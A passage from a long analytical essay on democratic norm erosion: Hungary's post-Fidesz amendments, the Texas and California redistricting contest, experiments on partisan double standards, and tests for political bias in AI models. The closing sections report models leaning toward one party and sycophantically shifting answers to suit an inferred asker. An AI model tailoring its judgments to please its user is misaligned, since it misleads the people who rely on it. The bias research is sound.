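Criticism from groups that spent years opposing Fidesz is better evidence, for the same reason that dissent within a party is. Human Rights Watch accepted that the government had a mandate to reverse the packing of state institutions, but objected that the plan lacked due process and gave the public only five days to respond. It compared the new age limit for constitutional judges to Fidesz's retirement law of 2011.

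In its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group in Budapest, took a more radical position than the government in one respect. It argued that fixed terms exist to keep institutions independent and deserve less protection when officials have used their posts to help dismantle the rule of law. It accepted that impeachment was unrealistic because the case would have gone to a court that Fidesz had shaped. It wanted parliament to end the terms of every constitutional judge whom Fidesz had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement, and to give the present opposition a real role in choosing their successors.

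That proposal would have removed more judges than Tisza did, but it is easier to defend in principle. It bases removal on the defect in the appointments and applies to every judge affected, whereas an age limit removes some of Fidesz's choices and spares younger ones. It also ties removal to a new procedure that would prevent Tisza from simply taking Fidesz's place. In practice, an opposition that boycotts everything could keep the court short of judges, so the new rules would need a way around a boycott.

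The committee firmly rejected the limit on members of parliament. Nobody had announced it before the election, and the government explained it without identifying the problem it was meant to solve. The committee observed that the limit would at first affect the opposition almost exclusively. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, TASZ (2026), also asked parliament to leave the idea for the new constitution. In the final text, parliament kept the limit and broadened it by adding the three-election rule.

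The committee also insisted on detailed written reasons. The draft gave little reason for removing Sulyok beyond a serious loss of public trust, which any government can claim. If parliament records exactly what an official did and why milder steps would fail, a later majority that wants to dismiss a president will have to show something comparable. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), written by committee staff after the vote, concludes that Sulyok's conduct could have justified his removal but that parliament never properly explained why.

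The Venice Commission has not yet issued its opinion. It sent a delegation to Budapest on July 2 and was expected to treat the matter as urgent, but moved it to the ordinary procedure when parliament passed the amendment. It later postponed the opinion from October. Sereg (2026), in *Nemcsak Sulyok Tamás, hanem a Tisza-kormány kérdéseire is válaszol a Velencei Bizottság*, reports that the commission will consider the matter on December 11 and 12, 2026, together with the government's questions about the new constitution. The opinion will be advisory and come almost five months after Sulyok left office.

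The Helsinki Committee relied on the standard the commission set out for Poland in March 2026. Under that standard, removing protected officials can be acceptable if the reasons are clear and public, wide consultation comes first, the people affected suffer no disproportionate harm, and an independent procedure selects their successors. Tisza's removals do badly on the first two requirements and, for the constitutional judges, on the last.

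### What has happened since

Early evidence suggests that the institutions Tisza changed can still restrain it. In November parliament passed a law on protecting state assets after about 26 hours. President Baka, whom Tisza had elected three months before, refused to sign it and sent it to the Constitutional Court. On December 3 the court struck down several provisions (Origo, *A kapkodás miatt kaszálta el a vagyonvédelmi törvényt az Alkotmánybíróság*, 2026). The court accepted the aim of protecting public property but found that the law unjustifiably restricted the rights of private investors in some funds.

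The ruling went against the government on a matter it cares about, since recovering public money is one of its main promises and Magyar was visibly annoyed. But nine of the 15 judges still date from the Fidesz years, so the ruling is weaker evidence of how independent the judges Tisza chooses will be. Baka's conduct is stronger evidence, because he used the power that Sulyok had accused the government of wanting to neutralize.

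On December 4 Magyar opened consultation on how to write a new constitution. According to 444's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026), a 40-member body would help the government prepare it. The governing party would name ten members, the opposition groups in parliament six and parties outside parliament four. The rest would come mainly from universities, legal bodies and civil society. The government also plans a referendum. This process is much more open than Fidesz's in 2011, but Tisza's two-thirds majority could still adopt any text it wants.

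Sadurski doubts that it is wise to fight "fire with fire" by using Fidesz's methods against Fidesz, and he leaves open whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy. His doubt applies more to the habit of rapid constitutional change than to any one removal, because a later majority could easily adopt that habit for worse purposes.

### Texas and California

A dispute over electoral maps in the United States raised the same question with fewer complications. In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw the state's congressional districts before the 2026 elections. Democratic legislators left the state for two weeks to deny the Texas House a quorum. After they returned, the legislature passed the map, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in August. Republicans hoped it would win them five more seats.

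California's Democrats answered with a map designed to take five seats from Republicans. The legislature needed voters' permission to set aside the independent commission's map, and voters gave it on November 4, 2025, by passing Proposition 50 with about 64 percent of the vote. The new map applies to the 2026, 2028 and 2030 elections, after which the commission resumes drawing the maps.

| State | Republican seats won in 2024 | Republican seats intended | Democratic seats won in 2024 | Democratic seats intended |
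|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 25 | 30 | 13 | 8 |
| California | 9 | 4 | 43 | 48 |
| Both together | 34 | 34 | 56 | 56 |

If both maps had worked exactly as planned, their effects would have cancelled out in the House, but each state's minority party would still have been underrepresented. Republicans would hold 8 percent of California's seats, though Trump won about 38 percent of the state's vote in 2024. Democrats would hold 21 percent of Texas's seats after winning about 42 percent of the vote. A Republican in northern California had no part in drawing Texas's map, and that voter's loss of a representative does not help a Democrat in Houston. These percentages of seats are the intended results. The seats a map actually yields also depend on how popular the parties are in a given year, so the outcome of one election is an unreliable guide to what the mapmakers intended.

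In the end, federal courts stopped neither map. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that they cannot hear complaints that a map unfairly favors a party, so opponents of both maps had to argue that the mapmakers had relied on race. A three-judge panel blocked the Texas map in November 2025, but the Supreme Court let the state use it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the motive in both states was "partisan advantage pure and simple". The courts refused to block California's map early in 2026.

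Proposition 50 has better democratic credentials than the Texas map. Voters approved it directly, it has an end date, and it leaves the commission in existence. But each of these points deserves only partial weight. Most Californians vote Democratic, so their approval can't substitute for the consent of the Republicans who stood to lose. The end date matters less because Texas will also have to redraw its map after the 2030 census. The practical difference is that a commission will draw California's next map, while legislators will probably draw Texas's. California also dropped a clause that would have put its map into effect only if another state acted first. Texas was about to act by then, but a clause cancelling California's map if Texas withdrew its own would have given Texas a reason to withdraw it.

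### Does retaliation deserve a different verdict?

The argument for treating retaliation more leniently is that one-sided restraint rewards whoever breaks a norm first. If Texas gains five seats and California does nothing, Republicans keep the advantage and have good reason to repeat the move. They have little to gain if they expect California to take five seats back, but that threat is credible only if someone occasionally carries it out.

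The events of 2025 give this argument mixed support, because retaliation kept the parties level but did not stop the contest from spreading. Texas passed its map even though Governor Gavin Newsom of California had already announced his plan to retaliate. Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina then redrew their own maps, each aiming at one more seat, and Democrats in Virginia began to amend their state constitution so that they could redraw theirs. Indiana's state senators refused to redraw their map, but their reasons may have had nothing to do with California.

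A more basic difficulty is that almost everyone who plays constitutional hardball claims to be retaliating. Texas Republicans pointed to Democratic gerrymanders in Illinois, and each party blamed the other for the Senate's rule changes. If claiming retaliation were enough to excuse a measure, nearly every measure would be excused.

An observer should therefore score a retaliatory measure on the markers as if nobody had provoked it. Provocation can then count as a defense, but only if someone who supported neither party would have seen the earlier change as entrenchment. Fidesz's election laws and its control of judicial nominations clearly qualify. So does the Texas map, since its makers sought five seats without a new census to justify redrawing. Four conditions then help to determine whether the response removes the advantage or creates a new one.

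A restoring measure should be proportionate, taking away about as much as the earlier government took and using the mildest means that would work. Its makers should publish reasons that others can check. If it gives one side extra power, it should be temporary, but a reform that limits both sides can be permanent. It should apply wherever a stated defect exists, rather than to a named target, and it should bind its makers as early as it binds their rivals.

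| Measure | Proportionate | Temporary | General in form | Binds its makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer two-thirds laws in Hungary | Yes | No, but limits both sides | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Eight-year limit on prime ministers | Partly | No, but limits both sides | Yes | Yes, by 2034 |
| Age limit for constitutional judges | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, as its own judges reach 70 |
| End of President Sulyok's term | Doubtful | Partly, since his successor is interim | No | No |
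| Limit on members of parliament | No | No | Yes | Mostly from 2038 |
| California's map | Yes, in seats | Yes | No | No |

The limit on members of parliament shows why it isn't enough for a measure to apply to everyone. Its wording treats every party equally, and it will eventually end the careers of Tisza's own politicians. But it responds to no particular abuse by Fidesz, and it bars many of the opposition's candidates eight years before it bars most of the government's. Counting only service from 2026 onward would have fixed this without hindering the stated aim of renewing parliament. The Twenty-Second Amendment in the United States exempted Harry Truman in much the same way. The limit on prime ministers has the same defect in a milder form, because it excludes one man who had already governed for 20 years, and Tisza had told voters about it in advance.

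California's map fails two conditions, but it is easier to defend than Hungary's limit on members because it matches a specific provocation and expires. It is still a gerrymander, and this defense would fail if Democrats tried to keep the map after 2030. An observer might reasonably call the map justified hardball while recognizing that it does damage.

None of the measures in the table addresses the rule that made the rest possible, the bonus that turns 54 percent of the vote into two-thirds of the seats. Magyar says that the election law will change along with the constitution and that the new rules will apply to the next election, due in 2030. Tisza now benefits from the bonus more than Fidesz did in 2022. If it adopts a system under which 54 percent of the vote can no longer produce a constitutional majority, it will give up its largest advantage and deny the same power to whoever governs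 next. If it keeps the bonus, its claim to be dismantling entrenchment will be much harder to believe.

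## Do people apply such standards evenly to their own side?

Hungarians who disliked the winner's bonus when it helped Fidesz must now decide whether they still dislike it when it helps Tisza. Political scientists have used survey experiments to put tens of thousands of people in the United States and other democracies in a similar position. Respondents generally claimed to value democracy, but on average they judged their own side much more leniently than the other.

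### Voting for a candidate who breaks a norm

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) surveyed 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' age, profession, party and policies, and gave some an undemocratic position. One said that a governor of their own party should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Others wanted to prosecute journalists, ban protests or draw districts that favored their party.

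An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. That would be enough to lose most close elections, but party loyalty weakened the effect. When the candidates came from different parties and neither held an undemocratic position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. That share fell to 54.8 percent when their party's candidate held such a position, so only about one in eight of the party's voters abandoned the candidate. In the pairings that most resembled real elections, the overall penalty fell to 3.5 percent. Respondents punished candidates more heavily for extramarital affairs or underpaying their taxes than for undemocratic positions.

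Graham and Svolik estimate that voters were roughly 50 percent more lenient toward violations by their own party's candidates. Democrats and Republicans showed this bias about equally.

A real election in Montana gave a similar result. The night before a special election for Congress in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted the next day. The assault cost Gianforte about 3.6 percentage points among election-day voters. He lost most of that support in moderate precincts and little in strongly Republican ones. Assaulting a reporter is a crime as well as an attack on the press, so some of those who turned against Gianforte may not have been thinking about democracy.

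### When the presidency changes hands

Surveys taken under a single president cannot show whether one party's voters care less about norms or have more to gain from breaking them at that moment. In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022) avoided this problem by asking Americans about hypothetical situations in which their own party was either in or out of power. Respondents supported norm-breaking policies more when they imagined their own party in power than when they imagined it out of power. The difference was larger among strong partisans and people who saw the other party as a threat.

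In *It's Not Just Trump* (2024), the same three researchers, Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, looked for this pattern in surveys taken under four real presidents. They used a question asked seven times between 2006 and 2021 about whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. About 11 percent of people whose party was out of the White House said yes, compared with about 27 percent of those whose party held it. The gap was 10 points when the president's party also controlled Congress and about 27 points when it did not. People became more willing to see Congress closed when it could obstruct their own president.

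Littvay and colleagues also asked about 16 kinds of norm-breaking in August 2020, under President Trump, and in December 2021, under President Biden. Average support for norm-breaking fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Across the two surveys, the parties' support was almost the same, at 34.1 percent for Republicans and 31.1 percent for Democrats.

Some differences between the parties persisted no matter who was president. In both years, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept a candidate's refusal to recognize an election result, and they became even more willing after Trump lost. Democrats were more willing in both years to change the size of the Supreme Court. The symmetry between the parties on average therefore did not extend to every norm. Majorities of Americans still rejected every item except governing by executive order,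 so most had not given up on democracy.

### Knowing about a breach or not seeing it

People who vote for a norm-breaker may know that the conduct is undemocratic and accept it to win, or they may not think it undemocratic at all. *Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?* (2023) separates believing that something happened from the later step of judging how illegitimate it was. A party's supporters can get either step wrong, or get both right and still vote for the party.

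Graham and Svolik's results seem to fit the first explanation. When the same respondents rated a list of practices one to three weeks before the experiment, the vast majority recognized that the ones later used in it were undemocratic. But people may condemn a practice in general and see it differently when their own candidate proposes it. One result suggests that they do. In races between two candidates of the same party, where rejecting the undemocratic one could not change which party won the seat, respondents still punished the undemocratic position less if both candidates came from their own party than if both came from the other.

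In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2023) tested the second explanation directly. In October and November 2020, about 3,300 Americans read short accounts of an unnamed senator's conduct. In one account, the senator hosted a dinner for a group that wanted more immigration or, in another version, less. Some respondents also read that the senator had promised the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations. In another account, the senator proposed either to raise taxes and ban business leaders from running for Congress for ten years, or to cut taxes and ban union leaders.

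Krishnarajan asked respondents whether they approved of the conduct before asking how it affected American democracy, so that they would be less likely to use the second question to express simple dislike. The table shows how many called the undemocratic conduct highly undemocratic.

| Respondents | When it served a left-wing policy | When it served a right-wing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 36% | 62% |
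| Right-wing | 51% | 27% |

The bias also affected how respondents judged ordinary conduct by the other side. When the senator did nothing improper and merely promoted a policy, 48 percent of right-wing respondents said that ordinary left-wing conduct made the country much less democratic, and 46 percent of left-wing respondents said the same of ordinary right-wing conduct. A public that judges this way will wrongly accuse its opponents of violations and overlook some by its own side.

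Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of respondents held views strong enough that they rated undemocratic conduct they agreed with as at least as democratic as ordinary conduct they opposed. The estimate comes from averages at each point on a left-right scale, so some of the people it counts will have judged more fairly.

A second survey, of more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, found broadly the same pattern, although the results were inconsistent in Israel and held only partly in India, Taiwan and Tunisia. *The critical role of political winners in safeguarding democracy*, from the University of St. Gallen, describes three further studies in Britain, in which winners and losers differed significantly in how they perceived breaches of democratic norms.

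Winning may make people less likely to notice violations of democratic norms. *Love Blinds?* (Huang 2026) reports an experiment, run shortly before the 2024 American election, that told some respondents their party was likely to win the presidency and both houses of Congress. They felt warmer toward their party, and that warmth was associated with a greater tendency to regard policies such as banning protests as democratic. The effect was small, but one encouraging message is a weak substitute for an actual victory.

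Each explanation is probably right for some people, and perhaps both are right for the same person at different times. The markers of erosion can help only people who haven't noticed that a norm is being breached. Someone who already knows that a new electoral map will keep an unpopular majority in office, and wants that result, learns nothing new from being told who benefits.

Naming a standard may not be enough to make people notice a breach they have missed. In a study by Krishnarajan, respondents chose the feature of democracy that mattered most to them, such as free and fair elections, before reading about a senator. When he later asked how the senator's conduct affected that feature, the bias remained. It was also larger for flagrant proposals, such as barring whole groups from Congress, than for minor misconduct.

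The markers have an advantage over a general question about democracy because they can be broken down into facts. A supporter of the ban on union leaders can argue that it is good for democracy, but cannot easily deny that it would stop union leaders from running or that their opponents would gain. None of these experiments tested the markers, so it is uncertain whether admitting such facts would change people's conclusions.

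### Correcting beliefs about the other side

Some people who knowingly accept norm-breaking regard it as self-defense. They expect the other party to break the rules as soon as it can, so restraint seems naive to them. This is a form of the argument for retaliation, except that the provocation may be imagined.

Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, surveyed 1,973 Americans and found that people were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed the other party's supporters would do so. They then ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. This made the partisans more committed to those norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

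Freitag and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Germany, which has several large parties instead of two. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to subvert norms was 0.25 among people who received no correction and 0.19 among those who did. This drop of about a quarter was slightly larger, in standardized terms, than the original effect.

These are the most hopeful results of the group, because they suggest that a factual mistake leads some people to knowingly tolerate norm-breaking. But the correction was about ordinary voters, not party leaders. A voter can learn that most Republicans or Democrats respect elections and still have good reason to fear a particular governor. Accurate information would not reassure voters if a rival party really were planning to entrench itself.

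### Do experts judge more evenly?

Expert ratings might seem to avoid the partisanship of voters. Since 2017, Bright Line Watch, a project run by American political scientists, has asked experts and the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Its experts are political science faculty at American colleges and universities. The October 2026 survey included 492 experts and 2,750 members of the public (Bright Line Watch, 2026).

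In September 2025 Republicans gave American democracy an average score of 58.5 and Democrats 43.6, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). The 15-point gap was the widest the project had recorded. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the experts' average was 54, closer to the Republicans' score than to the Democrats'. The comparison with experts is rough, because a score of 54 may not mean the same thing to a professor as to someone who rarely thinks about the question.

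The experts' average fell from 67 in November 2024, before Trump returned to office, to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began. It recovered to 60 by July 2026. These ratings don't follow individual events closely. The average rose by a point between April and September 2025, even though Texas adopted its new congressional map and the administration sent troops to Los Angeles and Washington, D.C., during that time. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) discusses both the map and the deployments.

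A later survey was under way when American forces struck Venezuela on January 3, 2026. The experts' rating fell from 60 to 56 after the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, according to *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, a conservative commentary from Liberty Nation. The drop looks like a reaction to the strike, though experts who answer late may differ from those who answer early. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) also notes that the survey overlapped with a large deployment of federal personnel to Minnesota on January 6.

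Liberty Nation accuses Bright Line Watch of left-wing bias, citing a website that rates the politics of news sources. The suspicion is reasonable because American political scientists lean Democratic, but a label on the organization is poor evidence that its ratings are wrong. In Liberty Nation's own figures, the experts' ratings stayed between 60 and 70 from Trump's first term to the end of Biden's presidency, so a Republican president was not enough by itself to push them into the fifties. The ratings could still have had a steady bias of a few points throughout.

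Other professions have also been pessimistic. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that a May 2026 survey of federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors found the rule of law was at its lowest level in at least a decade. This was the first such survey, so the comparison with earlier years presumably relies on respondents' memories.

### Have the experts become stricter?

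A bias that never changes cannot create a false trend. If experts always score a country 5 points too low, their ratings still show correctly whether it is improving. A growing bias is more serious because it can lower a country's score when nothing there has changed. Suppose a government has controlled public television for 20 years. In 2010 experts paid little attention to this control, but by 2020 they have read a great deal about Hungary and deduct 5 points for it.

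In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found a worldwide decline in expert ratings of democracy but not in objective records, such as how often incumbents lose elections and how many journalists are killed or imprisoned. The difference could be explained by experts becoming stricter. Little and Meng suggested that heavy coverage of democratic decline might have made experts more pessimistic, but they did not deny that democracy had declined in particular countries.

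Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who work on the V-Dem ratings, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective records cover only part of what democracy requires. Election results, for example, look the same whether an incumbent won 60 percent of the vote fairly or after allies bought up the television stations. They also argued that choosing and coding these records takes judgment too, and that Little and Meng had not shown that experts were becoming more biased.

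V-Dem has some protection against uneven standards because many of its experts rate the same fictional countries, which helps its statisticians adjust for how strict each expert is. A change in outlook that all the experts share is harder to detect. Such changes do occur among the public. In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that Democrats' view of Trump's first term had improved in retrospect. By then they had a second term to compare it with.

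Little and Meng have shown that a worldwide decline in democracy is less certain than the expert ratings alone suggest, but they have not shown that the experts are wrong. For someone assessing a single law, it matters more whether experts would judge it the same way if the other party had passed it. Researchers cannot test this with V-Dem's ratings or Bright Line Watch's averages, because both record judgments of real governments, and researchers cannot switch the party in power.

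There is therefore no undisputed human verdict against which to grade a journalist, foreign court or AI system that judges norm erosion. On many questions, agreeing with the public would mean agreeing with one party's supporters. Agreement with experts would be better evidence, but it could reproduce any bias they share. It is easier to check whether a judge treats both sides alike, because that does not require a correct answer. Krishnarajan's left-wing respondents were inconsistent when 62 percent of them condemned conduct that only 36 percent condemned on their own side, even if nobody can say what the right percentage was. This check can expose partisanship, but passing it does not establish good judgment, because a judge who condemned nothing would also pass.

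## Can an AI system apply the markers without taking sides?

Researchers can check language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for partisanship more easily than they can check people. A person who has just judged a Republican's conduct will probably notice when the same conduct comes up again under a Democrat's name, and may adjust the answer to look fair. A model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations and change only the party.

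### The same standard or equal blame

People who ask for a neutral verdict may want the same facts to get the same verdict whichever party acted, or they may want both parties to receive about the same amount of criticism. An observer can do both only if the parties have behaved about equally badly.

Suppose two parties have each governed for eight years and each has made 20 changes to constitutional norms. Nine of party A's changes and three of party B's eroded a norm. An observer who applies the same standard to both and catches two-thirds of the eroding changes will report six by party A and two by party B. To criticize the parties equally, the observer would have to ignore four of the six real problems found on party A's side or accuse party B of four more, at least three of them harmless. Equal blame also removes a reason to behave well, because party A could postpone the next election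 and still expect the observer to criticize party B just as harshly.

The markers can only provide the same standard for every party. Each marker concerns a single change, and none depends on how often an observer has already criticized the party that made it. Comparing the number of criticisms of each party therefore can't prove that the observer is biased or fair. Very lopsided totals are still a good reason to check how the observer chose the cases, because a list drawn from one party's complaints will produce them.

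Applying a standard evenly doesn't show that the standard is fair. Littvay and colleagues found Democrats more willing to change the size of the Supreme Court and Republicans more tolerant of refusals to accept election results. Markers that covered only courts would therefore flag more Democratic proposals, even if an AI system applied them evenly. Swapping the parties' names cannot reveal this bias, because it comes from the choice of markers.

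### How the party-swap test works

The party-swap test presents the same facts with the parties exchanged and checks whether the verdict stays the same. It has five steps.

1. Write a short account of the change, covering the old rule, the new rule, who voted for it, when it takes effect and what repeal would take. Leave out loaded words and guesses about motives, and ask a supporter and an opponent of the change to check it.
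2. Make three versions. One names the real parties, one exchanges them, and one calls them party A and party B. Leaders' names and anything else that identifies a party must change too.
3. Ask the model to score each marker from 0 to 2 in a separate conversation and to give a reason. If it scores all four together, a general impression of the party may affect every score.
4. Repeat each request, perhaps 20 times, and then repeat it with the account reworded but the parties unchanged. Models often answer the same question slightly differently, and rewording shows how far the scores move when nothing relevant has changed.
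5. Compare the gap between the party versions with the gap that rewording produces, and do this for many changes.

In an invented example, a state legislature ends the election board members' terms a year early and lets the governor, who belongs to the majority party, choose their replacements. The opposition votes against the change. The table gives a model's average scores.

| Marker | Republican majority | Democratic majority | Party A majority | Gap between real parties | Gap from rewording |
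|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps its makers | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weakens a check | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hard to undo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Rivals opposed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only the score for helping the makers is concerning. It differs between the parties by four times as much as rewording would explain, while the gap on weakening a check is no larger than the effect of rewording. The average with party A in charge falls halfway between the averages for Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that the model is too harsh on Republicans and too lenient on Democrats. The totals alone, 6.0 and 5.4 out of 8, would not have shown which score the difference came from.

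A gap in a single case is weak evidence of bias. If the model scored Republicans higher in 48 of 60 cases, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but 31 of 60 would probably be noise. The average gap can also mislead, because a model might be harsher on Republicans over voting rules and on Democrats over courts, and the two biases would cancel out. Testers should report how large the gaps are regardless of direction, as well as which party they favor.

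### Published tests that exchange names

The closest published design swaps countries instead of parties. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used 61 templates for hypothetical violations of international law, such as war crimes, and filled in each with an aggressor and a target country, then with the two swapped. Seven models classified each act under international law, rated its severity and argued each side's case. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs and scored the difference from 0 to 15.

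Any two long answers differ somewhat, so as a baseline the researchers ran the same scenarios with fictional countries and with real pairs that have no notable recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than these controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The researchers also reworded the opening sentence without exchanging the countries. Exchanging the countries added 1.24 points to the effect of rewording for countries in conflict or tension, and 0.57 points for the controls.

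For six of the seven models, the biggest increase was in loaded language. A test of the markers that recorded only the scores a model assigned would miss this, since the model could give two changes the same score but call one a reform and the other a power grab. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the lowest overall score, often refused to answer both versions of a scenario, so it looks more even-handed than it would if the score counted only substantive answers.

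*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to exchanging parties. The researchers collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They asked models to vote on each motion with no party named, then again with the motion attributed to each party in that parliament. Their index for a party is the change in the share of motions a model supports when the motions are attributed to that party. If a model backs 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named and 540 when they are attributed to party X, the index for party X is −6 percentage points.

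Right-wing parties received the clearest negative scores in all three countries, especially from GPT-4o mini. Positive scores were weaker and followed no consistent ideological pattern. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were mostly small and are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. A party's name can also be relevant to a vote, because it may indicate the purpose of a vaguely worded motion, but it is less relevant to whether a law postponed an election.

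*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, found a much larger skew. Six models had to choose the more plausible of two sentences that differed only in the party or leader named. In the US party comparisons, the models linked Democrats with 600 positive statements and 43 negative ones, and Republicans with 48 positive and 580 negative. These figures are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its strength, because a model that leans very slightly toward one party will choose it nearly every time when forced to pick, just as a strongly biased model would.

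### Where swapping breaks down

Removing the names does not disguise a famous case. A model told that a party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, adopted a new constitution the next year and lowered judges' retirement age to 62 can identify Hungary from its training text, even if nobody mentions Fidesz. Swapping the names may be worse, because it makes the account false. A model told that Democrats redrew the Texas map in 2025 may react to the falsehood rather than to the conduct.

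Abboud and colleagues ran into this problem. Two Qwen models, from China, rejected a scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22 and 14 percent, respectively, of the pairs involving conflict or tension. When the researchers left out pairs with a rejected premise, the average difference for the worse of the two models fell from 4.96 points to 3.27. They had tried to prevent such reactions by setting the scenarios in the future and using made-up place names. A test of the markers could likewise use invented states and altered numbers, but the further an account departs from the real case, the less it shows about how the model would judge that case.

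Bias can also enter through the choice of facts. An account of Israel's reasonableness law might mention Benjamin Netanyahu's corruption trial and leave out the other grounds on which courts could still overrule ministers. That account would raise the scores equally in both versions of the swap test, so the model would pass. The risk is greater when a model gathers the facts itself, because it may rely on critics for one party's changes and on official statements for the other's. One check is to have a supporter and an opponent write separate accounts and see how far the scores differ.

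Some facts cannot be swapped between the parties. The effect of California's 2025 map depends on where Democrats and Republicans live, so swapping the parties would mean swapping their voters too. The vote on the Fifteenth Amendment would make no sense with the parties swapped, because the Democrats' opposition depended on which party black southerners would support.

A party's record is harder to handle, because it can be good evidence. A party that denounced a practice in opposition and adopts it in office is more likely to be acting in its own interest. If a model has learned the party's record but the account omits it, the model's answers to the two versions may differ because of real information about the parties rather than prejudice. The best remedy is to write the relevant record into the account and swap it along with the names. That works for a few specific episodes, but not for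 everything a model has learned about a party.

### What AI developers measure

AI companies have published their own tests, but these measure something different. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, written from opposing political positions. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for one defending Republican health policy. A model counts as even-handed on a pair if it helps with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence.

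Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96 percent), Claude Opus 4.1 (95 percent), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94 percent), GPT-5 (89 percent) and Llama 4 (66 percent). The ranking is not entirely fair because Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran its own models with their usual standing instructions, which ask for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Later Claude models have scored about as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported 98.3 percent without standing instructions, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Most of that gain came from funny stories and persuasive pieces that argued for a political position.

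A model could get a perfect even-handedness score and still fail a party-swap test. It might write equally good essays for and against a court reform, yet call the reform erosion only when Republicans propose it. The score measures how well a model serves people with opposing views, but applying the markers requires it to judge an act.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers in the 2025 test, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. Agreement doesn't guarantee that both graders were right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

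OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's anger. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the earlier models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

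The result for charged questions matters when an AI system applies the markers, because few people ask about a disputed law in neutral terms. For example, a user who asks why one party is "stealing" the courts already assumes that the party is acting illegitimately.

### When the answer depends on who asks

A model may also change its answers to suit the person it seems to be talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much of the bias in earlier studies comes from this habit. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard political questionnaires, some drawn from Pew surveys of Americans. The Pew questions let them check whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They then repeated the questions with one added sentence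 identifying the asker as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

| Who was asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The table covers the 500 survey questions on which the parties disagreed most, and the ranges show the lowest and highest of the six models. When the asker didn't identify themselves, the models leaned left, as earlier studies had found. A Republican asker moved them much further than a Democratic one, partly because they started close to the Democratic end and had little room to move toward it. When the researchers asked the models which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, they named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. A model's account of why it gives an answer may be wrong, but this result fits the idea that the models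 treated the asker as an academic and answered accordingly.

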